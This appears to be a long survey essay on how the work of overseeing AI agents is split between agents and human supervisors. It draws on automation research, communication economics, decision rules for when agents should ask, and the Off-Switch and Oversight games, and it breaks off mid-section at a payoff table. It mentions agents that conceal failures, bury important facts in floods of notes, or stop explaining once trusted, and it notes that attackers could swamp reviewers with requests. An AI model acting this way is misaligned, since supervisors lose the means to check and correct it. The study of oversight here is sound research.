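# Dividing the Work of Oversight Between AI Agents and Their Human Supervisors

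## What it costs to oversee an AI agent, and who can bear the cost

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, in pursuit of a goal that someone has set for it. A chatbot answers and stops. An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes in five steps: it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats, until it finishes or needs a person. (Anthropic is the company behind the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.)

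The supervisor is the person who directs an agent and is responsible for checking its work. The coordination burden is all the effort the supervisor and the agent put into keeping the agent's work in line with what the supervisor wants. People disagree about how the two should share this burden, and the question matters more as agents take on longer jobs.

### A day's work

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants the checkout to accept a second currency. The job would take her about a day, so she hands it to a coding agent. Delegating a job of this size is now plausible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites an estimate from early in the year by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty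 and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was still fast. The five-hour estimate is for tasks the model completes only half the time, so someone has to find out which attempts failed.

She starts by specifying the task in a paragraph on what the checkout should do and when the job counts as finished. The agent reads the shop's code and begins to edit. An hour in, it stops to ask whether a refund should use the exchange rate from the day of purchase or the day of the refund. This is signalling, which means telling the other side that something needs its attention. It is also an interrupt, a pause in the agent's run that takes up human time. She is in a meeting, so the agent sits idle until she comes out and answers.

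Around noon, unprompted, she opens the agent's log and reads along for a few minutes. This is monitoring, which means watching an agent's actions while it works, whether or not it has asked for attention. She sees it rewriting the tax module, which belongs to another team, and halts it, so this interrupt comes from her. By mid-afternoon the agent reports that it has finished and gives an explanation, which is an account of what it did and why, with the evidence needed to check it. The agent lists the files it changed and the test results, and notes that it could not test one payment provider. She then begins her review, which means checking finished work before accepting it. She reads the changes, makes a trial purchase in each currency and finds a rounding error.

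The split between her decisions and the agent's is fairly typical. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). On average, each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, so a supervisor who writes a paragraph gets back several pages to read or leave unread. A model attributed the decisions by reading transcripts. The sample leaves out agents that run without a person in the conversation, so it probably overstates how much people steer agents in general.

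### Doing the work, paying for it, taking the loss

Someone can carry the burden of oversight by doing the work, paying for it, or suffering the loss when it fails. A human professional working alone mostly bears all three burdens, but with an AI agent they fall on different parties.

An agent can do much of the work of oversight. It can write tests, search the code for an answer before asking, flag its own doubts and draft the explanation. But it has no money, so someone else has to pay. The shop pays for the computing power used in each additional test run, or the agent's maker does if it sells the agent at a flat price. The shop also pays for the developer's hours. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, wants agents to reason about budgets expressed in money, time, computation and the risk of unrecoverable error. An agent could keep to such a budget,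 and might even negotiate for a larger one, but someone else would still have to provide the funds.

The agent bears none of the loss when an error slips past review. If the rounding error gets through, customers pay the wrong amount, the shop has to refund them, and the developer has to explain herself to her manager. Foster asks, but does not answer, who is responsible when an agent hands part of its task to a second agent and the second one fails.

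So the agent can take on the work of oversight, but not the losses when something goes wrong. This also affects incentives. A company that sells an agent at a flat price saves a little on every check the agent skips, while the shop and its customers suffer from the resulting errors. Reputation and competition give the company reasons to keep the checks, though how strong those reasons are will vary by market. A division of labour that looks efficient in terms of effort may therefore look worse once we consider who loses when it fails.

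### Why effort moves more easily than it disappears

If the developer had written only "Add euros to the checkout," she would have saved ten minutes in the morning. But the agent would have asked more questions, or guessed, and she would have found the guesses when she reviewed its work.

In *Leverage Laws*, Loosmore (2026) turns this intuition into a conservation argument. He divides the supervisor's time on a task into planning, interrupts and review, and bases a formula for human time per task on this division. He argues that every task requires a certain amount of information from the person, and that these three channels together have to carry at least that much. The person can choose only when to supply it. When planning is sparse, they have to supply more during interrupts, and when interrupts go badly, they have to supply more during review.

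Usage records also show information arriving late. For its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stops in a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions. Claude had stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases, and to offer a choice between approaches in 35%. When people interrupted, their most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. These counts don't show whether giving the information earlier would have cost less. Loosmore describes the later phases as more expensive, but lists the relative costs of the three channels among the things still to be measured. It is sometimes better to give information late. The developer might not have thought about refunds until the agent reached them, and writing a specification that foresaw every such case could have taken up her morning.

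Some of the supervisor's effort does disappear, because the agent can look up information that already exists in writing. Anthropic gives the example of an agent filing travel receipts that has a hotel charge flagged for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it offers to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive, and the supervisor answers one short question instead of explaining the policy. Loosmore expects accumulated memory of this kind to reduce interrupts towards zero, and expects review to follow as automated checks take it over. He expects planning to shrink to a minimum but not disappear, because each task brings something new that no memory could have anticipated. For example, the agent can't look up the refund rule until somebody at the shop decides what it should be.

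An agent that asks no questions also shifts effort to its supervisor. It may have understood everything, or it may have been wrong all morning, and the supervisor can find out which only by watching it or reviewing its work more closely.

Asking for approval too often can also weaken oversight. Many agents issue approval prompts, which ask a person to permit a specific action before the agent takes it. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to these prompts when a task involves dozens of them. This is approval fatigue, in which people start approving prompts without reading them. To address it, Anthropic added Plan Mode to Claude Code, which has the person read, edit and approve a whole plan before the agent acts. This moves the person's effort to the start of the task, where their judgement probably matters more. However, the agent may not follow the plan. *AI Agents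 Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points to research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to its later behaviour. If the agent departs from the plan, the work of finding the difference is left until review.

### Sheridan's supervisors and Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers were asking how to divide this work long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, including semi-autonomous systems that a person supervises without steering every movement. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the central figure in research on supervisory control.

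The term comes from management. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compares the operator of an automated system to a manager who gives staff general directives. The staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. The human supervisor repeats five steps, which are planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. The developer at the shop went through the first four steps in a day, and she will complete the fifth if she mentions refunds in her next instruction.

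Their report already proposes a division of work that gives most of the signalling and explaining to the machine. Because the supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in a complex system, the system should ideally supply only the information a decision needs, in the most understandable form, alert the supervisor to conditions such as failures, and suggest possible courses of action. Sheridan and Hennessy add that an operator who doubts the system may spend much more time checking its low-level functions. The amount of checking depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its actual record, and past some point the operator would rather do the job by hand. Making an agent more reliable therefore doesn't reduce the supervisor's work until she has grounds to believe it has improved.

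In the best-known warning, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In an industrial plant, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it isn't working. Automation itself makes both tasks hard for people.

Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log is a traditional but weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking the computer's decisions is even harder, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". The plant installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into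 account, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they seem acceptable.

Taking over also becomes harder. Skills fade without use, and operators are called to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an emergency allows no such preparation. Bainbridge also cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

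How much of this applies to AI agents depends on the activity. Bainbridge wrote about processes that cannot be paused, such as a chemical reaction or an aircraft in flight. The developer, however, can review the new checkout tomorrow morning with a fresh mind, so the half-hour limit affects her monitoring far more than her review. The limit applies fully where an agent can do something irreversible in the meantime, such as deleting a database. Agents are also harder to monitor than industrial plants in one respect. A plant operator can compare a reading with a target value, but an agent, as Foster stresses, generates its course of action while it runs, so nobody has a correct trajectory to compare it with.

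Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. The mechanism, which Bainbridge described, is plausible. Their evidence for agents in particular is weaker, since much of it comes from developers' own reports and studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing.

### Four answers

One answer is that the agent should do most of the work of oversight. It is present at every step, and its time usually costs less than a person's. It may also be the only one able to notice, when it has to choose, that an instruction can be read two ways. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations and counts these pauses as a kind of oversight. This works only if the agent recognises its own uncertainty and reports it honestly. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and Mitchell and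 colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures.

The arguments that a person must keep a core of the work vary in strength. Sheridan declared in *Automation* that automation has not replaced people and never will. In the 1980s, that view rested partly on the belief, recorded by Sheridan and Hennessy, that human supervisors cope far better than computers with non-routine situations. That reason has weakened as AI has improved. Loosmore's argument for a minimum of human planning does not depend on the agent's limitations, because someone has to tell the agent what is wanted this time, however capable it is. This supports a human role in setting goals, but it gives no reason for a person to read every line of the result.

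Because human attention is limited, it is appealing to use automated reviewers, which are AI systems that check or approve another AI system's actions or output. Foster expects automated supervisors to help where there is not enough human attention, but notes the difficulty of having a less capable supervisor, human or machine, oversee a more capable system. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about a mode of Claude Code that approves actions automatically. He accepted that it was a better solution than constantly asking people to approve actions, but also pointed to the 11% of cases in which the mode would not have prevented the action.

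Mitchell and colleagues write that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, whom companies tell to double-check outputs without giving them the means to do it well. They want developers, who build agents, and deployers, the organisations that use them, to carry more of it by design. Developers would group related actions so that a person can review them together, and would have software verify whatever needs no judgement. Deployers would schedule breaks and rotations, and would assign approvals to people who don't gain from them. Mitchell and colleagues address several objections: that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, that better tools and transparency will be enough, and that well-aligned AI will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. A more practical difficulty is that some of the proposed measures deliberately add to the supervisor's effort. One would have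 her record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that work this way.

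## Economic models of how to divide the effort of communicating

Several of these answers assume that an agent's time is plentiful and human attention is scarce. When the agent sends the developer a message, it can put effort into making the message clear, or she can put effort into working out what it means. Up to a point, either's effort can replace the other's. Psychologists and economists have modelled this trade-off between people for decades. Their models fit an AI agent well in some respects and badly in others.

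### Least joint effort

Saying something does not guarantee that the listener has understood it. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define grounding as the process by which two people both come to believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. The standard depends on the purpose, so a caller giving a name to directory enquiries spells it out, which would be odd in casual talk.

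In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) proposed that speaker and listener try to minimise their joint effort, and Clark and Brennan build on this. An older view held that a speaker should produce one complete, economical utterance that the listener can take in at once, but people start badly, correct themselves and let the other person finish the sentence. Minimising joint effort explains why speakers prefer to correct their own slips, since a speaker can do so in a word or two while a listener needs extra turns. It also explains why a speaker offers a rough description and waits for help when polishing it alone would take more work than the help does.

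Clark and Brennan list eleven costs of grounding. The speaker has to formulate and produce the message, and the listener has to receive and understand it. The other seven costs, which include delays and the repair of mistakes, fall on both. When the speaker is an AI agent, composing another page costs very little money, and the price of AI work keeps falling, but reading the page still takes the developer several minutes. If the aim is to minimize the total cost, the agent should do most of the preparation. It could find out what the shop's accounts already assume about refunds and offer her two options with the consequences of each, rather than ask her an open question.

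People do not reliably follow this recommendation with one another, though. Davies (2006), in *Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, examined recorded conversations in which pairs exchanged information so that one person could draw a route on a map. A speaker could first check that the partner's map showed a landmark, or could skip the check, give the instruction and risk spending longer clearing up a misunderstanding afterwards. Davies found that speakers each saved their own effort, sometimes making the dialogue and the finished route worse.

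Davies also discusses an earlier experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs, which gave some participants a strict standard (learn the route well enough to direct a driver) and others a loose one (estimate the driving time). Pairs who both had the strict standard talked longer but drew no better routes than pairs who both had the loose one. Mixed pairs did worse than either, and their strict members did particularly badly. The results suggest that a careful supervisor can't count on her own care to make up for a partner's lower standard, though all the participants were people and an AI agent may behave differently.

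### The cheapest cost avoider

Lawyers have a similar rule for accidents. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar at Yale, argued for placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider". *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972), the Spanish translation of a *Yale Law Journal* article, turns this into a test for courts. The court asks which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. The court does not decide itself whether a precaution was worth taking.

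The party that knows more about a risk may not be the one better able to act on it, and Calabresi and Hirschoff say that a court must then weigh the parties' relative advantages. This situation is common with AI agents. An agent working on a shop's code is well placed to notice that the code handles refunds inconsistently, and it can fix the problem in seconds, but the developer is better placed to judge how much a wrong refund would matter to the shop.

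These models also show how a plausible rule can assign the work to the wrong party. Suppose an accident would cost $100, and the injurer could prevent it for $5 or the victim for $50. If the law denies compensation to victims who could have protected themselves for less than the accident cost, the injurer can skip the $5 precaution and leave the victim to spend $50. The accident is still prevented, but for $45 more than necessary. A company selling an agent at a flat price is in a similar position if it leaves out a cheap automatic test because it expects customers to check the work by hand.

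Two recent works apply this reasoning to AI agents. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to warn that when several parties can each reduce a harm, making only some of them bear the loss can lead the others to take too little care.

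Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, restrict the popular cheapest-avoider rule to cases where care by either party is enough and care by both is wasteful, as when a diver and a swimmer are about to collide and either could move. Even in these cases, the rule can fail if the parties don't know each other's costs. Neither can then tell whom a court will hold liable, and each one's care lowers the expected liability of both. As a result, both take too little care, which Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call a tragedy of common safety.

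One example from the economic literature is a contract, which the drafter can make clearer or the other party can read more carefully. This fits some disputes over wording. But explaining and reading can only partly replace each other, because someone still has to read a contract or an agent's report, however clearly it is written.

### When understanding takes both sides

*Modes of Communication* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2004; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2005) models this dependence. A sender proposes something to a receiver. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. If the receiver accepts, the sender gains *s*, while the receiver gains *r*<sub>H</sub> if the proposal is good and loses if it is bad. Before any communication, the receiver believes the proposal is good with probability α, which measures how far the two sides' interests agree.

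The sender puts in effort *x* and the receiver puts in effort *y*, each between 0 and 1. The chance that the receiver comes to understand the proposal is *xy*, so there is no chance of understanding if either effort is zero. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before, and each side chooses its effort without seeing the other's.

The following example uses invented numbers to find the levels of effort that minimize the combined cost to the agent (the sender) and the supervisor (the receiver). Let the agent's effort *x* have a cost of *ax*²/2 and the supervisor's effort *y* a cost of *by*²/2, and suppose they want an even chance of understanding, so *xy* = 0.5. The combined cost is lowest when the two costs are equal, *ax*² = *by*², unless that would require more than the maximum effort from one of them. The table sets *b* at 1 and lowers *a*. For comparison, the last column gives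 the supervisor's effort if the chance of understanding were *x* + *y*, so that the agent's effort could fully replace hers.

| Agent's cost (*a*) | Agent's effort | Human's effort | Human's effort if efforts simply add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1/100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

Cutting the agent's cost of effort to a quarter halves the human's cost, from 0.25 to 0.125. Cutting it further doesn't help her, because the agent is already at its maximum effort and she has to supply the rest. Her minimum effort of 0.5 depends on that maximum. If the agent could reach 2, she would need only 0.25. But as long as the two efforts multiply, hers can never fall to zero, whereas if they add, it very nearly does. How much she has to do therefore depends on whether a message is closer to the multiplying case or the adding case. She may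 need to do almost nothing to understand a note that a test has failed, but she has to follow the argument in an account of why the agent restructured the tax code.

The table assumes that somebody sets both sides' effort for the common good. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, each side chooses its own effort and weighs that effort only against its own gain. Economists call this moral hazard in teams, after work by Bengt Holmström. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gives the central result: when effort is hidden and team members split exactly what they produce, no way of splitting it will generally lead them to put in the efficient amount of effort. Monitoring or penalties can help, but monitoring an AI agent is part of the coordination burden, so it uses up some of what it saves.

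With the same cost formula and *a* = *b* = 1, suppose that guaranteed understanding is worth 0.9 to each side. If both make full effort, each gains 0.9 at an effort cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.4. But if the human makes full effort, the agent's side does slightly better by reducing its own effort to 0.9. The human's best response is then 0.81, and the agent's best response to that is about 0.73. The decline continues until neither makes any effort, which leaves both worse off than if both had made full effort.

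Dewatripont and Tirole use cost curves that allow an outcome in which both sides make some effort. But each side's effort is still worth more when the other tries harder, so a fall in either side's stake lowers both efforts. If starting also has a fixed cost, communication at some point stops altogether instead of fading gradually. They also consider the case where the chance of understanding depends on the sum of the efforts, so extra work by one side leads the other to do less.

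This model fits the developer, since reading takes her time and she gains from it only to the extent that the report is clear. It fits the AI agent less well. An agent does not get bored with explaining, and how much it explains depends on its training, its instructions and the computing power its maker allows it, so the incentive that matters on the agent's side is mostly its maker's. The assumption that the sender always gains from acceptance is also questionable. It suits an agent that its maker has trained on whether people approve its work, but fits poorly if the training also rewards admitting failure.

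### Why trust can reduce explanation

Dewatripont and Tirole's *Modes of Communication* distinguishes supervisory decision-making, where the receiver only has to approve or reject a proposal, from executive decision-making, where the receiver has to understand the proposal to carry it out. The developer makes a supervisory decision when she accepts the new checkout, and an executive one if she has to maintain the code herself next month.

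Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the supervisor gains 1 from a good change and loses 4 from a bad one. Without understanding the change, she should accept it only if she thinks it at least 80% likely to be good. At 79%, the agent has to convince her, so both sides make an effort. If she comes to understand the change half the time, and the effort of reading takes 0.1 off her gain, she expects to gain about 0.3. At 81%, she would accept the change unread. More explanation could then only give her a reason to reject it, so an agent trying to get the change accepted stops explaining, and she stops reading because there is nothing useful to read. Her expected gain drops to 0.05, so she is worse off even though she trusts the agent slightly more.

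This drop doesn't occur in executive decisions, because the decision-maker can't act on what she doesn't understand. That gives some support to asking reviewers to do something with the work, such as explaining it to a colleague, before they approve it. Dewatripont and Tirole cite experiments in which people processed a message more thoroughly when they expected to explain it to someone else. In other experiments they cite, people thought about a message less when they knew they were one of several evaluators.

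It partly solves this problem if the sender knows whether its proposal is good. The receiver can then treat a poor explanation as a bad sign and reject the proposal, which gives a sender with good work a reason to explain it properly. Over a certain range of trust, this expectation sustains itself, but so does an arrangement in which nobody explains anything, and the model does not determine which will occur. A supervisor who wants agents to explain their work has to be willing to reject poorly explained work that may well be fine, which is hard to keep doing when the agent is usually right. This policy also depends on the agent having a fair idea of when its own work is bad.

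Dewatripont and Tirole find that if the first part of an explanation fails, the receiver infers that the sender may not care very much and puts less effort into the next part. If the receiver can see the quality of the explanation before deciding how carefully to read it, the sender has an extra reason to make it clear.

### The leverage ratio

These models deal with a single proposal. Loosmore, whose conservation argument appeared earlier, offers a way to add up the supervisor's time over a whole task. His leverage ratio is the human work an agent displaces, divided by the human time spent on planning, interrupts and review:

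*leverage = hours displaced / (planning + interrupts + review)*

In an invented example, an agent saves 20 hours of work. Its supervisor spends 2 hours on the task: 0.5 planning, 0.3 answering interrupts and 1.2 reviewing. Leverage, the hours saved per hour she spends, is therefore 10. Next time she plans for 0.3 hours longer, and interrupts fall to 0.1 hours and review to 0.6. Her total drops to 1.5 hours and leverage rises to 13.3, because the extra 18 minutes of planning saved 48 minutes of interrupts and review. If they had saved only 12 minutes, leverage would have fallen to about 9.5.

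The conservation argument explains why such trades are possible. If *I* stands for information, it reads:

*I*<sub>task</sub> ≤ *I*<sub>planning</sub> + *I*<sub>interrupts</sub> + *I*<sub>review</sub>

The relation is an inequality ("at most") because people can repeat themselves or specify more than the task needs. Each channel takes a different amount of effort per unit of information, including the effort of switching attention and of redoing work when an answer arrives late. The supervisor should send information through whichever channel takes the least effort for that task.

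Loosmore also argues that communication from human to agent is limited by how fast a person can express what they want, which he puts at roughly 20 bits per second for speech. Communication from agent to human is limited by how fast a person can take things in, and he thinks it has much more room for improvement, because the agent can choose its format and a good diagram may convey far more per second than prose.

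The total time for an exchange is the sum of the time spent communicating in each direction, so speeding up one direction reduces only that direction's share. Suppose information initially moves equally fast both ways, with 80% of it flowing from the human to the agent in planning and 80% from the agent to the human in review. If the agent's output then becomes twice as fast to read, review takes 40% less time but planning only 10% less. Better explanations from the agent will therefore do little for a supervisor whose main difficulty is saying what she wants.

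When a task requires no interrupts or review and only Loosmore's minimum of planning, its maximum leverage is the hours it displaces, multiplied by the fastest rate at which the human can convey information and divided by the amount of new information in the task. The minimum planning per job falls when jobs repeat. If a weekly report takes an hour to specify, planning averages about a minute per run over 52 runs, although somebody has to update the specification when the data or the software changes.

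The framework is a proposal with no measurements behind it. Researchers still have to learn how to measure the effort each channel takes, the novelty of a task, and even the hours displaced. Loosmore proposes an experiment that could prove him wrong. It would give people a faster way to instruct the agent, or a denser display of its results, and test whether the time saved falls in the phases he predicts.

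Parts of the argument are also weaker than the notation makes them look. The floor follows almost directly from the definition of novelty as information that no memory could anticipate. The prediction that review will disappear assumes that automated checks will become good enough to replace it. The conservation inequality adds information flowing in opposite directions, but no amount of reporting by the agent can supply a preference that the developer never expressed. The formula assumes that the task succeeds, so an agent that quickly produces plausible but faulty work for a supervisor who barely reviews it would score very well.

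### When messages cost nothing to send

Leverage counts only human time, and in the table above a cheap agent works at its maximum. But even a cheap agent's messages take people time to read, so it should not do all the communicating by reporting each decision and attaching every log.

Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, observed that as the cost of producing and sending information falls, the human receivers become the bottleneck. Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, modelled how this happens with advertising. Senders post a message whenever its value to them, multiplied by the chance that someone opens it, exceeds the postage. The receiver can't tell which messages are worthwhile without opening them, so she decides how many to open based on their average quality. When postage gets cheaper, senders with less to offer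 join in, so the average quality falls and she may open fewer messages than before. Anderson and de Palma note that 46% of bulk mail in the United States went unopened, and that making messages more expensive to send can increase the number people read.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's notes. Suppose an agent sends a developer ten notes a day, three of which matter, and she reads five at random. On average she sees 1.5 of the important ones. If the agent sends fifty notes, five of which matter, and she still reads five, she sees an average of 0.5, so she learns less even though the agent has disclosed more.

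In Anderson and de Palma's model, part of the problem comes from competition, since each sender ignores how its message crowds out the others. A supervisor with many agents may face a similar problem, unless one system sorts all their messages. Even a single agent with no rivals can flood its reader. Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, extended Dewatripont and Tirole's model to many senders and to one sender with many things to disclose. A firm that has to reveal an unwelcome fact about its product may bury it among irrelevant ones. Rules requiring plain language may not help, because the firm can make the product itself more complicated. Dewatripont and Tirole likewise describe managers who swamp a board of directors with minor information because saying too little would look suspicious.

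An AI agent may bury the important fact without any such motive if its training rewards thoroughness. Persson's point about complicated products also carries over to agents, since an agent can write a short, readable summary of a change far too large for anyone to check.

*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models how checking changes when writing becomes easy. Readers have a fixed amount of attention, and they choose whether to ignore each research paper, verify it or trust it unread, based on the author's reputation, meaning the probability that the author's work is correct. In Kuhle's illustration, a correct result is worth 1 and a wrong one does damage of 2. If verifying a paper takes effort worth 0.2 on the same scale, it is worthwhile for authors whose reputations lie between 0.2 and 0.9. As more papers compete for the same attention, the effort of verifying each one effectively rises.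 At 0.5 the range narrows to between 0.5 and 0.75, and at two-thirds it vanishes. Readers then ignore every author with a reputation below two-thirds and trust every author above it.

Kuhle's model describes science, and a supervisor has more control than its readers do, because she can tell an agent to produce less. But trusted senders end up unchecked in his model, and Dewatripont and Tirole reached a similar result by different reasoning. Kuhle's readers instead verify more if the attention needed to check a paper falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing one. In his example, they check everything by the time the cost of writing has halved and checking takes a quarter of the attention it did. So whether cheap AI helps the supervisor depends on whether it reduces the attention needed for checking faster than it adds to what she has to check.

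One remedy for overload is to make sending messages costly again. Van Zandt argues that this moves the work of screening from receivers to senders, who know what their messages contain. An agent could be limited to, say, three notes a day, so that it has to choose which to send. This would assign the sorting to the party that can do it with little effort, as Clark and Brennan's principle and Calabresi's would both suggest. However, Van Zandt finds that when messages are cheap to send, a tax on them benefits all the senders only if they get the money back or know enough about the receivers.

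An agent often doesn't know enough to judge what its supervisor needs to hear. Clark and Brennan describe speakers who cannot design a good utterance because they lack some fact about the listener. Such speakers offer a provisional version in a questioning tone and let the listener correct it. An agent can do this too, although it interrupts the supervisor, but it must first suspect that something is missing. When the shop's agent began rewriting the tax module, it had no reason to put that change at the top of its list if nothing in the code recorded that the module belonged to another team. In that case, a sentence from the developer that morning about who owned the module would have helped more than a report of any length.

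## Formal models of when the agent should ask and when the human should look

An agent that suspects something is missing still has to decide whether the gap justifies interrupting the human. The standard rule from decision theory is that the agent should ask when the expected loss it would avoid by asking outweighs the demand on the human's attention.

### The expected-value rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to software assistants. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the next step. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, worked on LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Each option had one value if the user wanted the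 appointment and another if not, and LookOut picked the option with the highest expected value.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that acting is worth 1 if the user wants the appointment and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0 if the user wants it and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.9 if the user wants it and 0.8 if not. The program should do nothing if the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 18%, ask if it is between 18% and 89%, and act if it is higher. If the user is busy with other work and asking is worth 0.2 less in both cases, the range for asking shrinks to between 36% and 67%.

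Several of Horvitz's twelve principles concern the division of work. The program should consider the user's attention when timing its offers, use dialogue to resolve the uncertainties that matter, and do less, but correctly, when it is unsure. Users should be able to start or stop the service directly, because the program will sometimes guess wrong.

The same rule applies to an agent that may be about to make a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that its next action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *q* the chance that the supervisor catches the error when asked, and *c* the cost of her attention. The agent should ask when

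*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an error would lose $500, the supervisor has an 80% chance of catching it when asked, and each question costs $2 of the supervisor's attention. The agent should then ask once the risk of error passes 0.5%. If fatigue halves the supervisor's catch rate, the threshold doubles to 1%, because each question prevents half as much expected loss.

The rule is applied to one question at a time, but the supervisor's fatigue depends on how many she gets. Suppose a day's work includes 10 actions with a 10% risk of error and 100 with a 0.7% risk, all above the rule's 0.5% threshold for asking. If the agent asks only about the 10 riskier actions, an alert supervisor prevents $400 of expected losses using $20 worth of attention. If it asks about all 110 and the volume halves her catch rate, she prevents only $340 of expected losses using $220 worth of attention.

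*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also concludes that too much escalation can reduce safety, and adds that an attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. Turan, its author, found only moderate agreement among reviewers about the risk of 125 agent actions, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A threshold that suits one supervisor may therefore be wrong for another.

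### Several agents sharing one person

When a person supervises several agents, each question also delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can either search existing records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each delay, search, question and answer carries a penalty.

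An agent with nothing else to do should search until a certain number of attempts have failed, and then ask the person. In one example, if notifying the person is no worse than 1.5 periods of delay, the agent should ask at once. If it is as bad as 8 periods of delay, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

An agent that rarely asks is not necessarily well designed. Wang and colleagues show that an agent should sometimes ask sooner when it has other work to do, because it can work while the question waits, whereas searching for the answer takes time away from the work. In their example, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions that they have since answered themselves can also increase the number of questions the person answers, even as it lowers the total cost.

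The best order for answering questions depends on all the tasks that are waiting. Suppose task A is urgent, but its answer is probably in the records, while the answer to task B probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only she can resolve, she should answer B first, because A's answer will probably turn up in the records, leaving her free for the third task. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score computed from each task alone always gives the best order.

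The proposed policy estimates how much each pair of tasks delays each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules. This supports using software that monitors all the agents to sort their questions, since no single agent has the necessary information and the supervisor would have to read every question to sort them herself. However, the model assumes that agents know, or can estimate, how likely a search is to succeed, and that every answer is correct. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) instead tests how well agents use a fixed budget of the user's attention on each task.

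### The Off-Switch Game

An agent may know that a question would help and still have no incentive to ask it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied this incentive in a model that later ones build on. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait so that a human can stop it. It aims to benefit the human but is uncertain what she wants. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if she always decides correctly, because she stops the action when it would be harmful. If she decides wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is also worth only 2, and if she errs more often than that, the robot does better to act. If the robot is 95% sure the action is good, waiting loses its advantage once she errs 5% of the time. The incentive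 to defer therefore depends on the robot being uncertain and the human being fairly reliable. The paper's example of an unreliable human is a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend this to a long task in which both sides repeatedly choose how much oversight to have. They start with a trained agent and do not alter it. At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses either to play (go ahead) or to ask. At the same time, the human chooses either to trust the agent or to oversee it.

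| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The human keeps, replaces or stops the action |

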